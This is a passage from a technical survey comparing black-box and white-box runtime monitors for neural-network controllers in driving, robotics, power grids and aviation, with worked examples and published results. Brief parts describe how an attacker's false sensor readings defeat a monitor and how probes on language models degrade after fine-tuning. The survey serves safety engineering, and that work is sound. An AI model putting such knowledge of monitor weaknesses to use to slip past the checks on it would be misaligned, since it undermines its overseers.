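Novelty is also a poor predictor of error. An input monitor can raise a false alarm when a car safely passes an unfamiliar building, and it can miss the failure when the car misjudges an ordinary junction on a clear day. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that methods which analyse inputs work for obvious anomalies but less well for subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions, and that no single monitor covers every risk.

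### Why a guarantee needs physical limits

For a monitor to carry a worst-case guarantee, someone has to prove that its silence means safety:

$$\text{no alarm at } (x,u) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x,u,w) \in S \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

As before, x is the state, u the command, w a disturbance and S the set of states from which the fallback can recover. In the running example, with disturbances of up to 0.1 and recoverable states up to 0.5 in size, the monitor can accept a command whenever

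$$|1.2x + u| \le 0.4.$$

Like the guards on single actions, this works for any network, because the proof uses only the physics of the system.

A low reconstruction error in SelfOracle would guarantee safety only if the driving network drove safely on every image with a low error, and proving that requires the network's weights. MarMot has the same problem, since a network that always steers straight ahead passes all five of its tests perfectly, even in a bend. A learned forecast can also be wrong, and statistical methods such as conformal calibration can limit how often that happens but not how bad the worst case is.

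Even for a physical limit, the guarantee depends on sound sensors, a correct model and a working fallback. A sensor is sound if its error never exceeds a stated size η. The monitor can then allow for the error by tightening its condition to

$$|1.2\hat{x} + u| \le 0.4 - 1.2\,\eta,$$

where x̂ is the measured state. At a reading of 0.4, a perfect sensor allows any command from −0.2, the actuator's limit, up to −0.08. With an error of up to 0.05, the highest acceptable command is −0.14.

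An attacker can make a sensor give false readings. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of mobile-phone networks, reports that the existing guarantees it identified assume either no error in the monitor's estimates or random error. Engineers can measure how often random errors make the monitor fail, but an attacker can make it fail at will. For example, if the true state is 0.9 and the attacker makes the sensor read 0.4, the monitor will accept a command of −0.08. The next state could then be 1.1, beyond the safety limit of 1.

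The model must also be correct, as in any closed-loop proof. If the true growth factor were 1.5, the same command at a true state of 0.4 could lead to 0.62, from which the fallback may not recover. The fallback must also work, because the alarm alone is only a warning.

The condition on sensors is easier to meet on a power grid than on a road. A grid operator can measure the current in a line with a known error, but nobody can state a maximum error for a vehicle's list of detected objects, because the list may leave out a pedestrian.

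## How white-box monitors work

A white-box monitor can use anything a network computes between its input and its output. It usually uses the activations, which the network computes anyway. Some monitors also compute gradients, such as how strongly a steering angle depends on each pixel, or run the network again with some neurons switched off.

The output alone may give no sign of trouble. A network that sets generator output returns a few numbers in megawatts and no indication of how reliable they are. A classifier does return something that looks like confidence. Its last step, called softmax, turns the scores z for the possible classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

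$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

These numbers can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a "probability" of at least 0.95.

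White-box monitoring assumes that such a picture produces unusual activations even when the network gives a confident answer. This evidence is indirect, because a car in traffic has no correct list of the objects around it to check against. The tutorial lists three other indirect ways to detect perception errors, which also work for conventional software: comparing sensors, applying known physics and checking that results stay consistent over time.

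### Patterns of active neurons

The simplest method records only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. It comes from Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and stored the on/off pattern of a layer near the output for every correctly classified image. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the new pattern isn't among those stored for the class the network predicted.

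Requiring an exact match causes many false alarms, so the monitor allows a margin, measured in Hamming distance. This is the number of neurons in which two patterns differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2. A monitor with a margin of 2 would accept one if it had stored the other.

In the two-generator town, the pattern is (on, off) below 100 MW and (on, on) above that. If training had covered only demands below 100 MW, a demand of 130 MW would raise the alarm with a margin of 0 but not with a margin of 1. If training had also covered higher demands, the monitor would never detect the faulty network's overshoot, because the faulty neuron switches on at the same demand as a correct neuron would.

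In Cheng and colleagues' 2018 test on handwritten digits, the network misread 1.19% of the images. The table below shows the effect of the margin, with their percentages converted into counts per 10,000 images.

| Margin | Alarms | Alarms on wrong answers | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

With a margin of 2, nearly a third of the alarms were correct, but the monitor missed 84% of the errors. On stop signs with a margin of 3, more than half of the alarms were correct. That result rests on very little data, since the published percentages are consistent with six errors among 11 alarms.

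The original monitor stored its patterns in a data structure that could handle only about 200 neurons, so in larger layers it covered only the neurons with the most influence on the output. According to the 2023 tutorial, a newer version keeps all the patterns in arrays on a graphics processor, which compares them in parallel.

### Boxes around familiar activations

An on/off pattern ignores how active a neuron is. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, recorded the range of each neuron's activation instead. Let T be the set of correctly classified training inputs in the class that the network has chosen. The monitor raises the alarm if, for any neuron i in the watched layer,

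$$h_i < \min_{x\in T} h_i(x) \quad\text{or}\quad h_i > \max_{x\in T} h_i(x).$$

Together, the ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron.

Suppose a camera network judges whether the road ahead is clear, and its last hidden layer has two neurons. On training images of clear roads, the first neuron's activation ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and the second's from 1.1 to 1.6. The network computes the probability of a clear road as

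$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(3h_2-2h_1)}}.$$

A new image with activations (0.5, 1.9) raises the alarm because 1.9 is above 1.6, although the output confidence p is 99%. An image with activations (0.5, 1.3) gives 95% and raises no alarm. Confidence is higher for the unfamiliar image because p keeps rising as h₂ grows, even far beyond any value that occurred in training. If the second image shows an obstacle that the network has failed to recognise, the output is wrong and the monitor misses the error.

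A single box can contain a lot of empty space. If the training activations formed two groups, one with values of 0.2–0.4 and 1.1–1.2 and the other with 0.7–0.9 and 1.5–1.6, a box around both would include (0.5, 1.3), even though no training image came close to that point. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort the activations into clusters and build a box for each cluster, so the monitor would raise the alarm at (0.5, 1.3).

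*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also builds boxes from training inputs that the network got wrong. Its monitor accepts an input that falls only in boxes for correct answers, marks it as uncertain if it falls in both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. If some wrong answers in training had activations of 0.4–0.6 and 1.2–1.4, the monitor would mark (0.5, 1.3) as uncertain even with a single large box for the correct answers.

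Box monitors are fast. Henzinger and colleagues checked 10,000 digit images in about two seconds on a laptop while monitoring four layers, whereas the on/off method took 17 seconds for one layer. Their tests covered only image classifiers, and they named controllers of physical systems as future work.

### Gaussian models

One odd training image can stretch a box a long way. A Gaussian monitor is less sensitive to such outliers because it stores each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and measures how far a new activation h is from the mean:

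$$z = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the activations followed a normal distribution, 99.7% would have a z between −3 and 3. The 2023 tutorial warns against assuming this and suggests Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. That inequality guarantees only that 89% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Guaranteeing 99.7% would take a range of about 18 standard deviations on each side, which would make the monitor nearly useless.

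Separate ranges also miss unusual combinations. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. If one is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the other is 1.5 below, neither is remarkable alone, but the combination is very rare. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by using the covariance matrix Σ:

$$d = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}.$$

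Here d is 6.7, compared with 1.5 if both activations were 1.5 standard deviations above their means.

*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines Gaussian ranges with clusters. Each range covers about 95% of a neuron's training values. In a layer of 64 independent neurons, all of them would be within their ranges for only about 4% of normal inputs. The monitor therefore counts the neurons outside their ranges and raises an alarm when there are too many.

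The threshold was set so that about 10% of the network's correct answers raised an alarm. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, the monitor with three clusters caught 22% of the network's mistakes on ordinary images, and the monitor without clusters caught 5%. Raising the alarm at random on a tenth of the images would have caught 10%. On traffic signs, the monitor caught 50% with clusters and 22% without. Many mistakes evidently produce activations that this kind of monitor classifies as normal.

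### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much each part of an image affects the output. In a simple version, the value for each pixel x_i is the size of the gradient of the steering angle s:

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes an early saliency-map monitor for PilotNet, a steering network. The monitor is a second model that learned to predict the error in PilotNet's steering angle by using the network's saliency maps. Training the monitor required examples with known errors.

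A later monitor, ThirdEye, needs no examples of failure. According to Grewal and colleagues, it turns each map into a score, either by averaging the pixel values or by measuring how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the map. SelfOracle applies the same autoencoder technique to the camera image.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose a map has four pixels, two on the lane markings and two on the sky, with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.0 in normal driving. If the steering depended on the sky instead, the values might be 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.45 in both cases, so only the autoencoder's score could reveal the change.

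Unlike SelfOracle's score, ThirdEye's depends on the driving network, so a faulty network can change it even if the camera image is ordinary. But Ayerdi and colleagues point out that computing the maps takes several runs of the network. A car may need extra computing power just for the monitor.

### Repeated runs and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons, scores an input by how much the answers vary between runs. For T runs with steering angles s₁ to s_T and mean s̄, the score is the variance:

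$$u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t-\bar s)^2.$$

Four runs might give angles of 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20 on a familiar road, and 0.40, −0.10, 0.30 and 0.20 on a confusing one. The mean is 0.20 in both cases, but the variance rises from 0.0002 to 0.035.

An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, and the monitor measures how much they disagree. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) treats ensembles and dropout as two versions of one method. Other researchers classify monitors by the signal they compare, which makes both methods output monitors. Unlike dropout, an ensemble can work with outputs alone. But it requires training additional networks, which a customer who has bought one finished controller usually can't do.

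Both methods need a lot of computation. Arunan (2026) reports in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* that dropout takes 10 to 50 runs per input. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computation to train and run as one network. Agreement does not prove that the answer is right, because networks trained on the same wrong labels will probably agree on the same wrong answer.

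### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information from the activations. The simplest is linear:

$$\varphi(h) = w^{\top}h + b,$$

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. To predict failure, an engineer can record activations from successful and failed runs and train the probe to tell them apart. This requires examples of failure, which are scarce if the controller is any good.

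Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, found a way to use successful runs only. They worked with π₀.₅, a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In a successful run of length T, they labelled each moment t with the fraction of the task still to come:

$$\zeta_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}.$$

They then trained a linear probe to estimate this fraction from the activations. In operation, the monitor subtracts the fraction expected at that time, based on the average length μ of successful runs:

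$$s_t = \varphi(h_t) - \Bigl(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\Bigr).$$

If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 0.8 of the task remains at that point, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which means the robot is well behind schedule. The monitor raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones.

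Their tests also show how much the training signal matters on new tasks. They trained monitors on three of the six simulated tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for every possible split. SAFE, a classifier trained on both successful and failed runs, had an AUROC of 0.896 on the unseen tasks, compared with 0.930 when it had trained on all six. A version of FAIL-Detect, which looks for activations unlike those in successful runs, fell from 0.904 to 0.634, probably because new tasks produce unfamiliar activations even when the robot succeeds.

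A progress probe suits tasks with a beginning and an end, so it would not suit a grid controller that runs continuously. A car can be behind schedule because of a red light, and a robot that does the wrong task at the normal speed may appear to be on schedule.

Larger detectors can pick up more complicated signs of failure. Arunan trained one on activations from five points in an image classifier and argues that these signs arise inside the network but disappear before the output. The evidence is weak. The proposed sign, a change in the frequency content of activations between layers, was only 1.9% larger for wrong answers. If the values follow a normal distribution, an effect of that size gives an AUROC of about 0.55. The full detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 and 0.96 in two training runs but only 0.50, no better than guessing, in a third that differed only in its random starting point.

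Advani (2026) points out in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* that even an accurate probe may only repeat information already available from the inputs and outputs. For a neural network that sets generator output, an engineer could train a probe to predict overloads, using a power-flow calculation to label the training data. But the same calculation can check each command directly and more reliably. Probes are more useful where no such check exists, as in interpreting camera images.

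### What a proof about activations can guarantee

A slight change in lighting can cause an activation monitor to raise a false alarm. Cheng met this problem on a laboratory race track, with a network that turned camera images into points for a vehicle to follow. He solved it by widening the monitor's ranges before use. For each training image, he used interval arithmetic to calculate the lowest and highest activation each neuron could reach if every pixel changed by up to Δ, and he made the monitor's ranges include all of these values.

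In the example of the clear road, suppose the image that set the second neuron's upper limit of 1.6 could produce activations between 1.5 and 1.7 after such changes. The new limit would be 1.7. Cheng proved that

$$\text{alarm at } x \;\Rightarrow\; \max_j |x_j - x'_j| > \Delta \ \text{ for every training input } x'.$$

An alarm therefore means that the input differs from every training input by more than Δ in at least one pixel. On the race track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, roadworks and ice about as often as before. At ten images a second, false alarms would fall from about one every 16 seconds to one every 80.

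The proof does not guarantee an alarm for an input far from all training data. The network may also be wrong on an input close to a training image. If an attacker changes a training image by no more than Δ per pixel and the network misreads the result, the proof guarantees that the monitor will miss the attack. A large Δ can also make the ranges so wide that the monitor hardly ever raises an alarm. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms detected little.

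All these alarms are hard to connect to a stated safety property. For example, an alarm that the second neuron is above 1.6 does not mean that a car is about to hit something. Wu and colleagues explain that learned components usually lack a clear specification of correct behaviour, so these monitors instead check whether the data looks familiar.

A box monitor can support a safety proof, however. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a method that verifies only the layers after the watched one, for every combination of activations inside the box:

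$$h \in \text{box} \;\Rightarrow\; g(h) \notin \text{unsafe outputs},$$

where g stands for the remaining layers. As long as the monitor raises no alarm, the output is safe in the stated sense. The proof avoids the camera image altogether, which makes the calculation far smaller than verifying the whole network.

Suppose the two-neuron layer also sets the car's acceleration, in metres per second squared, to h₂ − h₁. Inside the box, the acceleration is at most 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, so a limit of 1.5 holds for every image that raises no alarm. At (0.5, 1.9), the monitor raises the alarm even though the acceleration is 1.4, which is within the limit. At (0.5, 1.3), the car accelerates at 0.8, which is also within the limit, but there could still be an unrecognised obstacle ahead. The method can therefore prove limits on commands, but not that the network has recognised what is on the road.

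### What access costs

The supplier has to let the monitor read the chosen layers while the controller is running. Building the monitor also requires suitable data, usually the training set. A company that buys a finished controller may get neither the access nor the data. The extra computation is a smaller problem for most of these methods. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, SAFE and the version of FAIL-Detect that reads activations took less than 0.2 milliseconds per reading on a graphics card.

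Retraining is a bigger difficulty, because it can change what a neuron's activation means. Suppose a new version of the clear-road network gives the same outputs, but the two neurons have swapped roles. An image that used to produce (0.5, 1.3) now produces (1.3, 0.5), and the old box monitor raises an alarm on every clear road. A monitor that reads only inputs and outputs would be unaffected.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether linear probes still work after a model is updated. It used two language models, not controllers, and trained probes for four purposes, such as detecting harmful requests or personal information. The probes were not changed when the models were updated. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, did little damage. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 cases, and none fell below 0.70. After fine-tuning,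 which trains a model further, AUROC fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and about 14% of cases fell below 0.70.

The damage also depended on the probe's purpose. Across all updates, 57% of cases with personal-information probes had a large drop, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resembled them. An operator would have to retest the probe to discover such a drop.

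Duan could often repair the probes without retraining them. He ran the same unlabelled inputs through the old and new models, computed a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half of the lost AUROC.

The repair may work less well for controllers. A harmful request is harmful whichever language model receives it, so the probe's correct answers stay the same after the model is updated. But retraining can change when a controller fails, and engineers often retrain to fix old failures. A repaired probe might then predict the old controller's failures perfectly but miss the new one's, and the engineer would need to collect new failures and train the probe again.

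## Black-box and white-box monitors tested on the same task

A white-box monitor needs the supplier's cooperation, and retraining the controller can make the monitor unreliable. An operator has little reason to accept these drawbacks unless the white-box monitor catches failures that a black-box monitor would miss.

A probe that predicts failures well does not prove that access to the network's internals improves monitoring. In the two-generator town, the faulty network overloads generator A whenever demand exceeds 100 MW. Its second neuron also switches on above 100 MW, so a monitor that reads this neuron would predict every overload and have an AUROC of 1. A monitor that reads the demand meter would do equally well, and giving it access to the neuron would not improve its predictions.

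A better test is to train three monitors on the same failures, one using internal features, one using only what is visible from outside, and one using both. If the monitor using both does no better than the one using only outside information, internal access has added nothing that this kind of monitor can use.

### Two driving networks on recorded drives

Advani ran this test on VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images, and on LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the nearby lanes. For VAD, the black-box monitor received 24 numbers. Nine described the car's own state, three encoded the driving command, and twelve gave the positions of six points on the planned path over the next three seconds. The white-box monitor received 512 internal features from the planning part of the network. Both monitors were small neural networks trained on labelled failures.

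In the main test, a plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the path the human driver took. The table shows the AUROC for this definition of failure and four others.

| What counts as a failure | Internal features | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m to the side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
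| Heading more than 10 degrees off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Planned path comes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

The black-box monitor did better in four of the five tests. Adding the internal features to it produced no statistically clear gain in any of the four tests with results for the combination.

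LaneSegNet gave a similar result. It was counted as failing when the lanes it drew were on average more than half a metre from the real ones. A monitor that used the network's internal features had an AUROC of 0.780. One that used 167 measurements of the finished map, such as the length and curvature of its lanes and the network's confidence in them, reached 0.825. Combining the two gave 0.811.

The first three VAD tests favour the black-box monitor because it receives the planned path, which is part of the definition of failure. Advani therefore included the last two tests, whose labels depend on the road map and the true positions of other road users, neither of which the black-box monitor receives. It still predicted contact with the road boundary better than the internal monitor did, perhaps because fast or sharply curved paths reach the edge more often. For clearance from other road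 users, the two monitors were practically level, and an internal monitor that also used VAD's features for 32 road users did no better, at 0.697. Internal access seems most likely to help in the clearance test, so the combined result would have been useful there, but it is missing.

Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look, because a monitor given only the driving command predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795. It could do this because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. An operator could therefore use either kind of monitor to learn that turns are risky, but not to predict which turns would go wrong.

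### How much the missing gain proves

For LaneSegNet, adding internal features changed the AUROC by −0.0135 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). When Advani repeated the training five times, the average change was +0.006 (interval −0.016 to 0.027). These features are therefore unlikely to help this kind of monitor much, but an AUROC gain of 0.01 or 0.02 is still possible.

In this experiment, a simple probe extracted nothing useful from the internal features, but a more elaborate one might. With unlimited training data, the combined monitor would never do worse than the black-box one, because it could ignore the internal features. It did slightly worse in three of the four VAD tests, probably because the 512 extra inputs gave the training procedure more chances to fit accidental patterns. Advani also combined the scores of two separately trained LaneSegNet monitors, which raised the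 AUROC by 0.007, again too little to distinguish from chance.

The study covers only two networks, and the cars never drove the planned paths. A plan that differs from the human's may still be safe. At the three-second mark, 79.2% of the plans were more than 1 metre ahead of or behind the human driver, while 31.5% were more than 1 metre to the side. Many of the plans that the main test counted as failures may therefore differ only harmlessly in speed. LaneSegNet's test also leaves out lanes that the network missed, which could be more dangerous than lanes drawn half a metre off.

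### Weather and faulty networks in a simulator

An older comparison seemed to favour white-box monitors. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues tested monitors on 265 failures of a simulated car that had to stay on its track. Some failures came from weather or darkness missing from the training data, and others from deliberately faulty driving networks.

They scored the monitors by combining precision P, the share of alarms that were correct, with recall R, the share of failures caught:

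$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9\,P+R}.$$

A monitor can raise many false alarms and still do well on this score. One that catches every failure scores 0.77, or 77 on the table's scale, even if three of every four alarms are false.

| Monitor | Extreme weather and darkness | Milder weather | Faulty driving network | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle (camera image) | 92 | 76 | 57 | 12.8 ms |
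| ThirdEye (attention maps) | 66 | 47 | 84 | far longer |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 87 | 89 | 93 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100 | 90 | 93 | 17.7 ms |

SelfOracle, the black-box monitor, beat ThirdEye in unfamiliar weather, but ThirdEye did better when the driving network was faulty. SelfOracle caught 82% of the faulty-network failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, while ThirdEye caught 99% and 91%. However, more than half of ThirdEye's alarms in these tests were false.

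The ensembles, which Grewal and colleagues count as white-box monitors, did best overall. But this is little evidence of whether reading a controller's internal state helps. The failures had been recorded on earlier drives, and Grewal and colleagues trained new driving networks for the ensembles. These new networks apparently scored images from drives that other networks had controlled. If so, the ensembles caught the failures without reading anything inside the networks that failed. A customer with the training data could build such a monitor without access to the supplier's network.

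Dropout also required new networks. ThirdEye is therefore the clearest test of internal access among the monitors in the table. Across all the failures, it scored 66, compared with 75 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles.

### Robots that follow written instructions

The most recent comparisons use robot arms run by controllers such as π₀.₅, most of which plan several movements at a time. The tests cover several controllers and many tasks, but most of the failures are dropped or misplaced objects, so the results apply only partly to vehicles.

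*SAFE* (2025) argued for giving monitors access to a controller's internals. On tasks missing from the monitor's training, the better version of its classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.780 across four simulated settings. In the three settings where it could run, the best monitor that used only the planned movements averaged 0.737, compared with 0.795 for SAFE. In two of the four settings, though, a monitor that compared several sampled outputs did slightly better than SAFE. Generating ten outputs instead of one slowed the robot controllers by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

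SAFE was trained on labelled successes and failures, whereas the output monitors used fixed formulas, so its advantage in this comparison could come from the training rather than from the internal features.

In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained an output monitor. It receives the task description at the start and, at each step, the size of the planned movements, how much they differ from the previous plan, and the time elapsed. They trained it and SAFE on the same 50 runs per task and measured how well each predicted failure from the first quarter of a run.

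| Robot controller and test suite | Familiar tasks, SAFE | Familiar tasks, ActProbe | New tasks, SAFE | New tasks, ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.589 | 0.714 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.809 | 0.763 | 0.679 | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 | 0.774 | 0.615 | 0.763 |
| π₀.₅, RoboCasa, short tasks | 0.737 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.738 |
| π₀.₅, RoboCasa, long tasks | 0.747 | 0.827 | not tested | not tested |

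SAFE and ActProbe performed almost equally on familiar tasks, averaging 0.762 and 0.773. On new tasks ActProbe did better, scoring 0.738 to SAFE's 0.648. Huang and colleagues suggest that the internal features mix the robot's behaviour with the scene's appearance, so a small classifier learns what the training tasks looked like. Hesitant or jerky movements look much the same from one scene to another.

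They also tested the monitors on a real humanoid robot, without retraining them. A monitor was right if it raised an alarm on a failed run or raised none on a successful one. ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 runs, SAFE in 5 and the third monitor in 1, while a coin toss would have been right in about 12. The alarm thresholds came from a simulator with a different robot, which may be why all three did badly.

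Bhardwaj and colleagues compared more kinds of monitor on 600 simulated runs of π₀.₅. The table shows how well each distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

| Monitor | Reads | Learned from failures | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, image version | Camera images | No | 0.881 | 0.667 | 7.3 ms |
| FIPER, action version | Planned movements | No | 0.793 | 0.843 | 1.1 ms |
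| Robometer, fine-tuned | Camera images | Yes | 0.922 | not tested | 550 ms |
| FAIL-Detect, activation version | Activations | No | 0.904 | 0.634 | 0.17 ms |
| Progress probe | Activations | No | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.03 ms |
| SAFE | Activations | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 | 0.12 ms |

Comparing the two versions of FAIL-Detect is close to a controlled experiment, because they use related methods on different data. The version that read activations was 0.023 better on familiar tasks and 0.033 worse on new ones. Among the monitors that had learned from failures, SAFE was only 0.008 ahead of Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model that monitors the robot from camera images. The clearest benefit of internal access here was speed, with SAFE running more than 4,000 times faster because the robot's own network had already done most of the image processing.

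The progress probe is better evidence that internal access helps, because it did well on new tasks without any failures to learn from. None of the black-box monitors in the table matched it on that test, but Robometer was not included in the test, and ActProbe was not in the study.

Results on a real robot arm were less clear. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the progress probe at judging individual moments, but the plain mean of their six task results is 0.72. The published averages may weight the tasks differently. The plain mean is 0.76 for the activation version of FAIL-Detect, 0.70 for fine-tuned Robometer, 0.63 for the best of the smaller image and action monitors, and 0.58 for SAFE. Each task had only ten failed runs, so a few unusual runs can change the ranking. On pouring coffee beans, the progress probe scored 0.26, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

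None of the internal monitors gave much early warning either. At a threshold that raised a false alarm in 5% of successful simulated runs, one version of SAFE had caught 11% of the failures after a quarter of the run, and the progress probe had caught none. By halfway, they had caught 37% and 19%.

### Finding a runway from the air

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the normal approach. The second checked simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges. The third was a box monitor on the network's last layer before the output. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images.

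| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The black-box monitors did little better here than rejecting images at random, since discarding a random fifth of the images would also have caught about a fifth of the errors. The internal monitor caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half the false alarms. Together the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they rejected so many good results that Dario and colleagues consider the combination unfit for a safety-critical system.

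This is an advantage for internal features, but only over weak black-box monitors, neither of which used the network's output. A monitor that checked the size and position of the detected runway, or the network's confidence in it, might have matched the internal one, as the map measurements did for LaneSegNet. The internal monitor also used the raw scores just before the output, which a supplier could provide without revealing the rest of the network.

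When Dario and colleagues added blur, fog or noise to the images, the order often reversed. Under light noise, the image monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The internal monitor caught less than 6% of those errors and rejected 46% of the correct results. This may be because it examines only the runways the network detects. If noise hides the runway completely, the network detects nothing and the monitor has nothing to check. It does, however, reject detections that are unusual but correct.

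### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which black-box monitor is used for comparison. When Advani defined a VAD failure as a large deviation or a new collision, the internal monitor had an AUROC of 0.844. A black-box monitor had 0.753 with the car's state and the driving command, and 0.815 with the planned path and the command. Either comparison alone would suggest that internal access helps. But with the state, path and command together, the black-box monitor reached 0.900. Some studies include no black-box monitor. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares its failure detector with one that reads the full activations. This comparison can show whether a few named features are enough, but not whether a monitor needs internal access.

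The definition of failure also matters. A robot may move smoothly and consistently and still achieve nothing, for example if it keeps reaching for the wrong cup. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a monitor of consistency between successive plans cannot detect such failures. Its system, Sentinel, adds a model that judges the robot's progress from video. The missing information was therefore available from outside, but the first monitor did not use it.

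Another reason is how operation differs from training. Bad weather changes the image, so an image monitor can detect it directly. A fault in the driving network leaves the image unchanged until the car begins to drift, so an internal monitor can detect it sooner. Monitors that treat anything unfamiliar as a failure may raise false alarms on new tasks. An engineer who tests only one kind of change may therefore choose a monitor that fails on another.

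None of these experiments used a grid controller, where a probe would add little to a power-flow calculation. Perception has no such calculation, but even there a good description of the network's output can be enough without a probe.

### The two kinds side by side

The last column separates measured results from conclusions based on reasoning. The measurements come from particular simulators, robots and language models, so they indicate what is possible rather than what to expect from another controller.

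| | Black-box monitor | White-box monitor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information used | Inputs, outputs, physical measurements and, if available, its own sensors | Activations or gradients, which it can combine with outside information | Definition |
| Warning time | SelfOracle caught 94% of simulated driving failures one second ahead and 64% three seconds ahead | ThirdEye caught 93% and 82%, with more false alarms | Measured by Grewal and colleagues |
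| Computing cost | From 0.25 ms per reading for a small image monitor to 550 ms for a large one | From 0.03 to 0.18 ms for monitors that read activations; attention maps cost far more | Measured by Bhardwaj and colleagues; attention maps by Grewal and colleagues |
| Supplier access | Inputs and outputs, sometimes training data | Live access to internal layers, usually training data too | Reasoning from the designs |
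| Effect of retraining | A physical rule stays valid, but a learned monitor may not; ActProbe had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.70 when moved to a different robot controller | Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of language-model probes by 0.05 or more in about half of cases | Physical rule: reasoning; the rest: measured by Huang and colleagues and by Duan |
| Independence from the controller's errors | High with separate sensors and software, low if it shares the camera or the perception network | Low, because a disturbance that misleads the network can mislead the monitor too | Reasoning, supported by the runway test under noise |
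| Possible guarantee | No alarm means that the fallback can still keep the system safe, if the sensors, the model and the fallback are sound | No alarm means that the output stays within a proven limit, which says nothing about whether the network has read the scene correctly | Mathematical proof under stated assumptions |

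## Setting the alarm threshold and what it can promise

For any monitor, someone has to choose the score at which the fallback takes over. A good AUROC does not determine this threshold, because AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a controller fails on one decision in 100,000, and its monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal decisions. Any monitor with these rates has an AUROC of at least 0.94. In ten million decisions there are 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 95, but it also raises about 100,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. With p for the failure rate, d for the share of failures caught and f for the false-alarm rate,

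$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p+f\,(1-p)}.$$

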